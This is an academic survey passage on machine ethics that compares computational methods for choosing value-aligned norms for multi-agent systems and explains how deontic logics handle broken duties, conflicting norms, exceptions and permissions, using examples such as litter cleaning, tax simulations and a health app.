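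A machine can reason with this ranking as with any other. But the ranking came from the law, so a designer who is still choosing between laws cannot use it as a reason to prefer that law.

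## Choosing norms by the values they promote

A designer can choose between sets of norms by comparing how well each would serve the relevant values. The logicians discussed so far rank actions or outcomes and derive permissions from the ranking. A group of computer scientists, many at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, instead rank the values themselves, for example safety above speed, and have a program compute which norms to adopt. They do this when setting the rules for a whole group of agents, not each time an agent has to act.

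### Judging actions before norms

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto et al., 2023) describes a method of this kind in detail. In its running example, agents walk between two points and sometimes find litter in their way. An agent can kick the litter aside or carry it to a bin. The relevant values are civility and timeliness.

For each value, the designer first scores how good or bad it is to do each action (d) and to skip it (s). Both scores run from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). They cannot both be positive or both be negative, because under a single value an agent cannot deserve praise both for cleaning and for not cleaning. Otherwise, the designer sets them independently. For example, skipping the cleaning is neutral for civility because the litter is not the agent's own.

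| Action | Civility: doing | Civility: skipping | Timeliness: doing | Timeliness: skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean litter in the way | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean all litter in sight | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A promotion function turns these judgements into a degree of value promotion for each norm, again between −1 and 1. Serramia and colleagues require any such function to meet several conditions:

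- The degree depends only on d, s and whether the norm is an obligation, a permission or a prohibition.
- If permitting an action promotes a value, an obligation to do it must not demote that value, and a prohibition must not promote it.
- If an action is neutral both to do and to skip, every norm about it is neutral.
- If doing the action is praiseworthy, permitting or requiring it must not demote the value. If doing it is blameworthy, permitting or requiring it must not promote the value, and requiring it must be at least as bad as permitting it.

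Many functions meet these conditions. Serramia and colleagues propose a linear one:

- obligation: (d − s) / 2
- permission: k · (d − s) / 2
- prohibition: (s − d) / 2

The designer chooses k, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a permission counts compared with an obligation. In the litter example, k is 1. An obligation to clean litter that is in the way then promotes civility by (0.8 − 0) / 2 = 0.4 and demotes timeliness by 0.5, since (−0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5.

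The formula is stricter than the ethical theory behind it because it cannot treat an act as good but optional. Serramia and colleagues adopt the view from the literature that an obligation promotes a value if the action is good to do and bad to skip, whereas a permission promotes it if the action is merely good to do. Cleaning is good for civility and skipping it is neutral, so on that view civility supports only a permission to clean. But the formula gives the obligation a positive score, and no choice of k gives the permission a higher one.

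### From ranked values to a set of norms

To combine the values, the program gives each one a weight, which Serramia and colleagues call its relevance. The lowest value gets a weight of 1, and each higher value gets the sum of all the weights below it plus 1. Four values in strict order would have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. To score a norm, the program multiplies how much the norm promotes each value by that value's weight and adds the results. If civility ranks above timeliness, the obligation to clean litter in the way scores 2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.3. The last column of the table shows the scores with the ranking reversed.

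| Candidate norm | Promotes civility by | Promotes timeliness by | Score, civility first | Score, timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean litter in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Agents must clean all litter they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Agents may kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The score of a set of norms is the sum of its members' scores, but only sound sets are eligible. A set is sound if it contains no pair of norms that the designer has marked as incompatible or redundant. For instance, a duty to clean litter is incompatible with a permission to kick it, and a duty to clean all litter makes a duty to clean only the litter in one's way redundant. Every pair in the litter example is marked in one of these two ways, so the program can select at most one norm.

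The search for the best sound set is a binary integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each norm nᵢ has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the set includes the norm. The program maximises

x₁ · score(n₁) + x₂ · score(n₂) + …

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every incompatible or redundant pair. Three norms hardly need a computer, but 30 norms form more than a billion sets, and off-the-shelf solvers can handle such problems without listing them all.

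If the designer ranks civility above timeliness, the program selects the duty to clean litter in the way. If the designer reverses that order and leaves the actions unchanged, the program selects the permission to kick.

### How much the numbers decide

A ranking says that civility matters more than timeliness but not how much more. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal way to turn a ranking into weights. Their rule makes civility count twice as much. Let w be the weight of civility divided by the weight of timeliness, so that w is 2 in the example. Measured in units of timeliness, the three norms score 0.4w − 0.5, 0.5w − 1 and 1 − w. The best choice then depends on w as follows:

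| Weight of civility relative to timeliness | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Between 1 and 1.25 | No norm, since all three have negative scores |
| Between 1.25 and 5 | Agents must clean litter in their way |
| Above 5 | Agents must clean all litter they see |

All three choices are consistent with putting civility first. The ranking alone gives no reason to prefer one of them, so the program's single answer depends on the weights. It also depends on the judgement scores. If cleaning litter that is in the way were worth 0.4 for civility instead of 0.8, the duty to do it would score −0.1 instead of 0.3, and the best choice would be either no norm or the duty to clean everything, which both score 0. Designers can at least check for this by varying each number within a plausible range and seeing whether the selected norms change.

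The result depends on the list of candidate norms as much as on the weights. Serramia and colleagues have the decision maker supply the list, and their own list omits a prohibition on kicking litter. With civility first, their formula would give that prohibition a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, well above the winner's 0.3. If the designer classed it as compatible with the duty to clean up litter that is in the way, the two together would score 1.3.

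A complete list of candidates causes a different problem. Suppose it includes an obligation, a permission and a prohibition for the same action, which score S, kS and −S respectively. When S is positive, the permission can at best tie with the obligation. When S is negative, the prohibition wins. A permission therefore never wins outright, however the designer sets the weights. With timeliness first, the permission to kick wins in the example only because nobody listed a duty to kick, which would also score 1. The designer thus makes some of the moral judgments before the program starts, by deciding which norms are reasonable candidates.

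### Adding up across norms

Three of the same researchers, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, had earlier criticised this way of adding scores in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). Their example is an airport border where free movement ranks above safety. One candidate norm lets everyone cross freely, which promotes free movement. Three others, which require a passport, a security check and a customs form respectively, each promote safety. With a weight of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, the first norm scores 2 and the three safety norms together score 3, so the program would select the safety norms even though the designer ranked free movement first. The 2023 method also gives two ranked values weights of 2 and 1 and adds up the scores of norms, so it can produce the same result.

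The 2020 paper avoids this with a lexicographic order. It compares two sets by how many norms each contains from the most preferred class, and moves to the next class only if they tie. In the airport example, this is equivalent to giving free crossing a weight of 7 and each of the six safety norms a weight of 1, so that all six together cannot outweigh it. The designer has to say only which values each norm promotes, not how much it promotes them. The authors argue that the amount is hard to determine and that converting qualitative information into numbers is prone to error and bias.

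Because the lexicographic method gives up degrees, it would rank two duties in the litter example equally. The duty to clean litter in the way and the duty to clean all litter both promote civility, but cleaning all litter takes much more of the agents' time. The method would also let a slight gain for free movement outweigh any loss of safety. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the designer meant by ranking one value above another.

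### A trial with survey data

Serramia and colleagues illustrate their 2023 method by using 2017 answers from the European Values Study to choose norms for Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. The candidate norms permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples and divorce where it is justified. The two values are religion and permissiveness.

The share of respondents who called religion important in their lives gives the weight of religion, and the remaining share gives the weight of permissiveness. The judgements come from two other questions, on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. Average answers are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the average among religious respondents used as the judgement from the standpoint of religion and the average among the others as the judgement from the standpoint of permissiveness. The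 score for not doing an action is the negative of the score for doing it. In Sweden, permitting adoption scores 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56.

| Country | Religion important to | Permitting adoption | Permitting divorce | Norms selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.56 | 0.70 | permit both |
| Albania | 72% | −0.62 | −0.29 | prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 22% | 0.07 | 0.25 | permit both |

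The comparison supports one of Serramia and colleagues' conclusions, that a ranking of values is not enough. Swedes and Czechs rank the two values in the same order, but religious Swedes are clearly favourable to same-sex parents (0.44), while religious Czechs are slightly unfavourable (−0.09).

It is weaker as evidence that values should guide the choice of norms. Weighting each group's average answer by its share of respondents and adding the results gives roughly the average answer of everyone, so a pollster who ignored the two values would get much the same scores. The adoption question is also about the quality of parents, not about what the law should allow.

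The method also turns mild disapproval into a ban. Albania's −0.29 corresponds to about 4.2 on the survey's scale, where 1 means that divorce is never justifiable and 10 that it always is. Any average below the midpoint of 5.5 leads to a ban. "Value-aligned" here means in line with average opinion, so someone can accept every figure in the table and still think that a ban would wrong the couples concerned. Serramia and colleagues describe their approach as inherently utilitarian and list the usual objections to utilitarianism among its limitations.

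### Judging a norm by what follows from it

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) judges norms by their consequences, whereas in the litter example nobody checks whether a norm makes the street cleaner. The paper models the world as states and the actions that lead from one state to another. Holding a value means preferring some states to others, and a number between −1 and 1 gives the strength of the preference for moving from one state to the next. A norm changes where actions lead. With a 20% income tax, for example, payday leads to a state in which the worker has less money than without the tax. A norm's alignment with a value is the average preference for each step, taken over the paths that are possible once the norm is in force. Since there may be too many paths to list, a program samples them at random.

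Sierra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma as their example. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player gains nothing. They compare no tax with two taxes. A progressive tax reduces a gain of 9 to 4 and a gain of 6 to 3, and leaves a gain of 3 unchanged. A flat tax takes a third of every gain. To measure inequality, they divide the gap between the players' total gains by the larger total. They sample 20,000 games of ten rounds each.

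The progressive tax promotes equality best whenever one player always makes the same choice and the other chooses at random. The flat tax does no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the ratio of their totals unchanged. When both players choose at random, neither tends to get ahead, and the three options do equally well.

Sierra and colleagues also try other interpretations of equality, including one that counts only the player's own gain. For a player who always cooperates, that interpretation ranks having no tax first and the progressive tax last. A program cannot determine whether such a preference reflects equality, so the designer has to check what each value means before trusting the result.

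### Searching for norms by simulation

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, go from comparing given norms to searching for new ones. They write norms with adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate, and use a program to find the numbers that best serve a value. In their simulated society, 200 agents start with random amounts of wealth, and 10 of them always try to evade tax. In each round, the state taxes each fifth of the population at its own rate, invests the money at a 5% return and redistributes it in shares that also vary by fifth. It also catches and fines some evaders.

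Each value needs a measurable stand-in. For equality, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. For fairness, they use the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. They multiply the two scores, so a set of norms does well only if it promotes both values.

The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with a random population of tax systems, simulates the society under each, and scores the final state. It then blends the numbers of pairs of high-scoring systems to produce new systems, keeps a few of the best old ones, and repeats until the best score is high enough or stops improving.

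| Optimised for | Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth | Chance of catching an evader | Fine | Alignment (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 44% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% | 45% | 56% | 0.93 |
| Both | 2%, 79%, 56%, 65%, 59% | 31% | 77% | 0.66 |

Under the system that is best for equality, everyone ends up with similar wealth, but most evaders become the richest agents. The system that is best for fairness heavily taxes the upper groups, where uncaught evaders end up, and gives the money to the middle groups. Its fines are no larger than those of the first system. Law-abiding agents in the upper groups pay the same high rates, which many people would call unfair, but the stand-in for fairness only measures where evaders end up.

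The simulation also shows how norms depend on one another. Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among team members. It averages how much a norm improves the result when added to each possible combination of the others. For equality, the tax rates get a credit of 0.50 and the fine only 0.01. For fairness, the fine gets 0.42 and the detection rate 0.46. A fine achieves nothing if the state never catches anyone, so its value depends on the detection rate. The integer program of Serramia and colleagues gives each norm its own fixed score, so it cannot represent this dependence.

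Equality and fairness can also be treated as separate objectives instead of being multiplied together. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) use a multi-objective evolutionary search to find norms for agents who differ in their values. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) also treats each value as a separate objective, whether or not the values are compatible. This avoids an arbitrary formula, but one tax system may then be better for equality and another for fairness, and somebody still has to choose between the two systems.

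### When the two approaches disagree

The approaches need different kinds of knowledge.

| Approach | What people supply | What the program finds |
|---|---|---|
| Serramia and colleagues | candidate norms, pairs that conflict or overlap, a ranking of values, scores for doing and skipping each action | the best sound set of norms |
| Sierra and colleagues | norms to compare, a model of states and actions, preferences between states, how agents choose | which norm serves a value better |
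| Montes and Sierra | norms with adjustable numbers, a simulation of the society, a measure for each value | the best numbers |

If agents obey the norms, and people judge actions good or bad mainly because of their usual effects, the approaches should often agree. They disagree when a norm does not have the effects people associate with the action. For example, if people judge tax evasion to be bad for equality, a prohibition on evasion promotes equality according to the formula of Serramia and colleagues. In the simulation, however, catching and fining evaders barely affects equality, because 10 evaders among 200 agents have little effect on the overall distribution.

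They can also differ in the other direction. If the tax authority secretly read everyone's private messages, it might catch more evaders and improve the fairness score. This would count in favour of the practice in the simulation unless the designer had included privacy in the description of the states. A designer who judges actions directly can score reading private messages as blameworthy regardless of its results.

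Montes and Sierra argue that only observed outcomes can show how far a norm supports a value. They object that the earlier work of Serramia and colleagues encodes this support without further justification. The 2023 method partly answers the objection by deriving the support from judgements about actions. But it still takes those judgements as inputs and cannot correct them by observing what agents do under the norm.

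Simulations have a similar gap when agents do not adapt. In the tax example, agents in the second-poorest fifth can lose 79% of their wealth in a round without starting to evade tax. Montes and Sierra fixed the agents' behaviour to keep the example simple, but their method also allows agents who make decisions. The results would then depend on how well the designer modelled those decisions.

The prisoner's dilemma shows that fixed behaviour can hide a norm's effect on incentives. Without a tax, two players who cooperate gain 6 each and two who defect gain 3 each, so players have a reason to keep cooperating over many rounds. Under the progressive tax, the norm that does best for equality, both pairs end up with 3 each and that reason disappears. Players who choose at random do not react to this, but players who learn would probably defect more. The equality score would not reveal the extra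 defection, since two defectors are perfectly equal.

### What it means to serve a value

All these methods need someone to say what a value means in a particular setting. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes a general data structure for this, which resembles Van de Poel's hierarchy. A broad concept such as fairness is at the top, narrower concepts are below it, and properties that a program can check are at the bottom. Each element has a degree of importance, and a concept's importance must be an average of the importance of the elements directly below it.

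Osman and d'Inverno use the example of uHelp, an app through which people ask others in their social network for everyday help. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should ask for much more help than they offer. A community that supports older people rejected this definition because the older people mostly ask for help and do not volunteer. It understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno keep both interpretations in one structure and change the importance of each property according to the community.

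One method scores how well a community's behaviour aligns with a value by multiplying the importance of each of the value's properties by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, then dividing the total by the number of properties. Suppose fairness has two properties. Give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while even division of work has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment with fairness is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. This score is hard to interpret without its maximum, which is only 0.75 here because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance.

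This model is more flexible than a score for each action, because a property can describe either an outcome or an action, such as lying, that is never acceptable. The model also makes disagreements about the meaning of a value visible. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) report in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia hold categorically different values, which is one reason they want to elicit values from the people concerned instead of starting from a universal list.

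It is easy, however, to make a mistake when writing a value as a checkable property. Give and take is described as members not asking for more help than they offer. But the paper's formula requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, and the satisfaction score rises with that ratio. A program that ran the formula as printed would give its best scores to members who ask for a lot and offer little. A reader can spot this error because the formula is short and is explained in words beside it, but a similar error would be much harder to find among hundreds of properties.

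### Learning values from data

Recent work tries to reduce how much designers must write by hand. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) aims to infer a society's value systems from people's preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same aim and uses reinforcement learning with several objectives instead of one. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to obtain rewards. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies individual agents and adds inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour what it seems to be pursuing.

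Methods like these could supply the weights that Serramia and colleagues derive from a ranking alone. Data on how much timeliness people give up for civility would be a better basis for the weights than a rule that always doubles them. But people's choices also reflect their circumstances. Someone who drives to work may care about the environment but have no bus to take. A designer could also ask a language model to estimate the judgement scores. The formula would produce a result whether or not the estimates were accurate, so the designer would still have to compare them with the judgements of the people the norms will affect.

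Learning values also does not settle whether they justify anything. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that the trend towards reinforcement learning has sidelined the philosophical literature that was once more central to machine ethics. To give clearer criteria for when a learning agent's behaviour counts as moral, they draw on metanormative theory, which studies what it is for something to be a reason or an obligation.

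### Doubts about encoding values at all

A more general challenge comes from van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, who write about robots that keep learning new skills after their release. They argue that full alignment with human values is impossible in theory as well as in practice, and give four reasons, drawing on earlier work:

- Not everyone can take part in choosing the values, and it is unclear who may choose for the rest.
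- A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- Values change over time.
- Designers may be unable to encode values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

The methods above face each of these difficulties. Serramia and colleagues assume that the value system is already known, which they list as a limitation. The survey illustration applies a national average to everyone. The reversed formula for give and take is a minor example of the fourth difficulty.

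Van Lier and colleagues also object to maximising alignment, since a very closely aligned system can still do something unacceptable. They compare robots to a playground, where builders cannot guarantee that children never fall, so they limit the height of the equipment and put soft ground underneath. Similarly, van Lier and colleagues want developers to show that the remaining risk is limited, that they can justify it to those who bear it, and that people can revise the assessment later. In the litter example, the norm that scores 0.3 is better than two others but may still not be good enough to adopt.

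One reply is that choosing norms does not require full alignment. The program only has to find a better set than the designer would have found without it, and the designer can run it again when values change. Osman and d'Inverno's model allows for such changes by letting each community add properties or change how important they are. The objection also applies most strongly to robots whose future behaviour nobody can foresee, and less to an app with four possible actions, which is far less likely to surprise its designers.

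Designers can also add constraints to the integer program, for example to rule out any norm that demotes a protected value by more than a fixed amount. In the survey example, a constitution that protects minorities could remove both prohibitions from Albania's list before the program runs.

The proposal of van Lier and colleagues also requires people to choose norms. They want developers to introduce a robot gradually, first in organisations such as museums and hospitals, where the people affected identify which learned behaviours to allow. These behaviours form an authorised envelope that binds the robot when it later enters private homes. The envelope is close to an acceptable set, and the people who draw it up still have to decide which behaviours serve their values. A scoring method could help them compare options, but it cannot determine who should take part in the decision.

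## Inference rules for exceptions, conflicts and broken duties

Once people have chosen a set of norms, a machine has to judge each action by reasoning from those norms and the facts. Standard deontic logic does this badly when someone has broken a norm, when two norms conflict, or when a norm has exceptions. It also cannot express deadlines. Most repairs specify which inferences the machine may make.

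### Broken duties

Many norms are about what to do after a violation, for example "if you return the books late, you must pay a fine". Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known puzzle about them in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in four sentences:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
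2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Write g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation into standard deontic logic leads to a contradiction:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
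|---|---|---|
| 1 | O g | first sentence |
| 2 | O(g → t) | second sentence |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | third sentence |
| 4 | ¬g | fourth sentence |
| 5 | O g → O t | from line 2, by the second axiom |
| 6 | O t | from lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬t | from lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬t | from line 6, by the third axiom |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Rewriting either conditional to avoid this makes it redundant, although in English each sentence adds something. If the second sentence becomes g → O t, it follows from the fourth, because a conditional of this kind is true whenever its first part is false. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first.

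Without the third axiom there is no line 8, but Jones still has a duty to tell his neighbours and a duty not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* objects that no such dilemma follows from sentences like these. In its example, you promise to help a friend and have a duty to apologise if you break the promise. If you break it, the logic also implies that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, avoid it by combining obligations only when each is independent of the violation of the others. The duty to apologise arises from the broken promise, so their program keeps the two duties separate.

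### Factual and deontic detachment

Most logicians now think that conditional obligations need their own notation, such as the O(q/p) of dyadic deontic logic. The reasoner then needs a rule for detachment, which means drawing an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. There are two candidates:

- Factual detachment: from O(q/p) and p, infer O q.
- Deontic detachment: from O(q/p) and O p, infer O q.

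In Chisholm's case, deontic detachment gives Jones a duty to tell his neighbours, because he ought to go, while factual detachment gives him a duty not to tell them, because he doesn't go. A reasoner that uses both rules without restriction derives the contradiction again.

Factual detachment is useful because it gives advice for the machine's actual situation. But suppose, in a version of the gentle-murder example, that Smith is going to kill his mother. Factual detachment then implies that he ought to kill her gently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a future wrong Smith can still avoid should not make another, slightly lesser wrong obligatory. A machine that predicts its own behaviour has the same problem. If a car plans to break the speed limit, the rule "if you speed, stay within 10 km/h of the limit" would turn its plan into a duty to speed.

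Deontic detachment lets a machine work out in advance everything a duty involves. If a robot must deliver a parcel, and must ring the bell when it delivers, it can infer that it must ring the bell. But this conclusion assumes that the robot will deliver the parcel. Hansson gives a counterexample in which you are morally required to come to a conference and not to come unannounced. The second requirement means that you must either stay away or give notice that you will come. Since you must not stay away, deontic detachment yields a duty to give notice. Hansson rejects this because you should not give notice unless you come.

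A defender can reply that you ought to both visit and give notice, so giving notice is part of what you ought to do. That is reasonable if the two actions are treated as one plan. But a machine that stores "give notice" as a separate task can end up announcing a visit it will not make.

Rejecting factual detachment altogether, as the best-alternatives semantics for O(q/p) does, also has a drawback. It raises the question, posed in the encyclopedia, of what use such conditionals are if nobody can ever detach anything from them. A common compromise allows factual detachment only when p is settled, meaning that nothing can now change it. Smith can still spare his mother, so he has no duty to kill her gently. Jones ought to go, and to tell his neighbours he is coming, until it is too late for him to get there. After that, he ought not to tell them.

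This works less well for Chisholm's original story. McNamara and Prakken point out in *Introduction*, a survey of deontic logic, that Jones may decide not to go while he still has time. His decision doesn't make his absence unalterable, yet he should not tell the neighbours he is coming. Timing also fails to separate the duties in Prakken and Sergot's example of a holiday cottage. The cottage must have no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Both duties apply while a brown fence is standing.

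### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones handle such cases with two kinds of "ought". An ideal obligation depends on what is possible regardless of what the agent decides, and an actual obligation depends on what is still possible given the agent's decisions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their system implies that you ideally ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but that once you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. The two obligations do not contradict each other. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) applies this system, among other logics, to reasoning by language models.

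The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether ideal or actual obligations should guide action, since nobody can satisfy both. A machine could act on its actual obligations and use the ideal ones to record violations. However, deciding to break a duty would then remove that duty from the machine's actual obligations. Similarly, Smith's decision to kill his mother would make killing her gently an actual obligation. A designer can avoid this by treating only facts outside the machine's control as fixed. A flat battery would then release a robot from a delivery, but the robot's own decision to skip the delivery would not.

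The system also has a flaw that Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, proved with the proof checker Lean. James takes an exam with grades from A, the best, down to F. If his grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. In the 2022 version of Carmo and Jones's system, the argument continues as follows:

1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be A, so it ought to be "A or C".
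2. Given C or D, the grade ought to be C, so it ought to be "A or C".
3. Therefore, given A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. If an A is ruled out, "A or C" is still possible, so it is still obligatory given B, C or D.
5. Therefore, given B, C or D, the grade ought to be C.

The conclusion of this argument is that James ought to get a C even though he could get a B. Its fourth step relies on a rule that carries an obligation over to any narrower set of possibilities in which it can still be met. That step fails under the best-alternatives rule, because B is the best grade left. A machine must also reject this inference, because it needs to move to its second choice when its first has failed.

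### Conflicting duties

Take again the clinic's policy that obliges the health app to report a reading (r) and the privacy rule that obliges it not to, which together contradict the third axiom. If the designer simply deletes that axiom, the app can still derive a duty to do anything at all:

1. O r
2. O¬r
3. O(r and ¬r), by agglomeration, the rule that combines two duties into one.
4. O q for any statement q, by necessitation (a duty extends to whatever it entails), because a contradiction entails every statement.

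For example, q could be "the app deletes all its records". Logicians call this deontic explosion. To stop it, the designer has to give up the consistency axiom and at least one other axiom or rule.

| What the designer gives up | Effect on the conflict | What the reasoner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Only consistency (the third axiom) | Both duties stand, but everything else becomes obligatory too | The ability to give any useful verdict |
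| Consistency and agglomeration | Both duties stand separately | The ability to combine duties that do not conflict |
| Consistency and necessitation | The app has an impossible joint duty, but nothing follows from it | The step from "send it encrypted" to "encrypt it" |
| Consistency and the rule that a contradiction entails everything | The app has an impossible joint duty, but it stays contained | Parts of ordinary reasoning with "not" |

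The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a reasonable conclusion that each of the last three repairs blocks. Suppose you have promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to meet him. You also ought to visit Tom and, if you visit him, to hand him a letter. None of the three repairs lets you conclude that you ought to hand over the letter, even though the visit to Tom has nothing to do with the conflict over Jones.

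Restricting agglomeration to compatible duties does not stop the explosion by itself. From the duty to report the reading, necessitation gives a duty to "report it or delete all records". That duty is compatible with the duty not to report, so the reasoner may combine them. Satisfying both requires deleting all records without reporting, so deleting all records becomes obligatory.

*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) deals with this by controlling the order of the steps. In this logic, using one rule can block another rule later in the same proof. The reasoner first combines compatible duties and only then draws out their consequences. It can therefore still reason from an original norm of the form "report it or ask the user", but it cannot create such a norm from one side of a conflict. Adaptive logics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, give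 up a rule only for the duties that are in conflict, so they would let you conclude that you ought to give Tom his letter.

Many conflicts between norms come from circumstances rather than logic. For example, you have agreed to meet someone for lunch, but your child is choking and you must rush to the hospital. No contradiction appears until the reasoner is given the fact that you cannot do both, so it needs facts about what is possible as well as a list of norms. Almost everyone agrees that the duty to the child overrides the appointment, and the reasoner also needs a way to represent that priority.

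### Exceptions and priorities

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but to allow for exceptions, it sometimes must. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask for it, but it does not follow that I should if I also know that it contains a deadly poison. To handle such cases, a reasoner can use defeasible rules, whose conclusions stand unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides them.

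*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives an example of two rules that can conflict. If Fido is a dog, you ought not to kill Fido. If Fido is a dog and is attacking a child, you ought to kill Fido. A reasoner that knows only that Fido is a dog concludes that you ought not to kill him. When it learns of the attack, it has to withdraw that conclusion, which requires knowing which rule has priority.

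One method is to prefer the more specific rule. The second rule about Fido has all the conditions of the first and one more, so a program can rank the two rules by comparing their conditions. But often neither rule is more specific. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a park where vehicles are forbidden to enter but there is a duty to enter in an emergency. Neither rule's conditions include the other's, because some emergencies don't involve a vehicle and some vehicles arrive when there is no emergency. When both rules apply and nobody has ranked them, the paper's logic derives neither the prohibition nor the duty.

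Another method ranks rules by source, as lawyers do when they place a constitution above a statute. A health app could place the law above the clinic's policy and the clinic's policy above the user's settings. This helps with conflicts between norms from different bodies but cannot settle one between two rules in the same document. It can also give a different result from preferring the more specific rule, since the higher body may have issued the more general one.

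The designer can also rank individual rules explicitly. Governatori and colleagues do this for an Australian law that forbids credit activities without a licence. One rule forbids the activity, another permits it for licence holders, and the designer states that the second is stronger. An explicit ranking can settle any conflict that someone has foreseen. However, 100 rules form 4,950 pairs, and a new rule may conflict with any of the old ones. A designer can combine the methods, for example by trying an explicit ranking first, then source, then specificity. If none of these settles a conflict, the program should report it.

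Letting the more specific rule override the general one can give the wrong result with contrary-to-duty rules. "If Smith kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently" has a more specific condition than "Smith ought not to kill his mother", but if it replaced the general rule, the murder would no longer count as a violation. Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, therefore distinguish exceptions, which cancel an obligation, from violations, which only overshadow it and leave it in force.

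Suppose another rule in the cottage example allows fences at cottages on a cliff. A fence on a cliff then violates nothing, because the exception cancels the ban. A white fence elsewhere still violates the ban, although it is better than a brown one. A program can often tell exceptions from rules about broken duties by checking whether the rule's condition is itself a violation, as having a fence is but being on a cliff is not.

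### Weak and strong permission

An action is weakly permitted if no norm in force forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm expressly grants it. When norms conflict, an action can be weakly permitted without being strongly permitted. In the park example, Governatori and colleagues' logic cannot establish that entering is forbidden or that it is obligatory, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. A driverless ambulance would be free to do either, even though one rule requires it to enter and the other requires it to stay out. A program should therefore distinguish cases where no norm applies from cases where norms conflict and nothing resolves the conflict.

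Strong permissions often serve as exceptions. Suppose U-turns are forbidden at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the designer writes the exception as an obligation and gives it priority, every car that reaches the sign must make a U-turn. Governatori and colleagues instead suggest using a defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. The sign then removes the prohibition without creating a duty. They add that an explicit permission is useful even where no prohibition exists, because it can prevent a later one from applying.

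Standard deontic logic classifies every action as obligatory, forbidden or optional, so it cannot represent an action that the norms don't cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of websites that stored people's search data before any law covered this. One remedy is to add an operator meaning "according to this normative system". A program can then record that the system neither permits nor forbids an action, and apply a default.

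The choice between the permissive and the restrictive default matters most in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose the health app detects that its user has fallen and is not moving, and no norm mentions falls. The app could call the user's sister, sound an alarm, post the user's location publicly or do nothing.

| Default | What the app may do after the fall | What the default relies on |
|---|---|---|
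| Whatever is not forbidden is allowed | All four, including posting the location | Somebody has thought of every harmful action |
| Only what is granted is allowed | None of the four, unless somebody has granted inaction | Somebody has thought of every necessary action |

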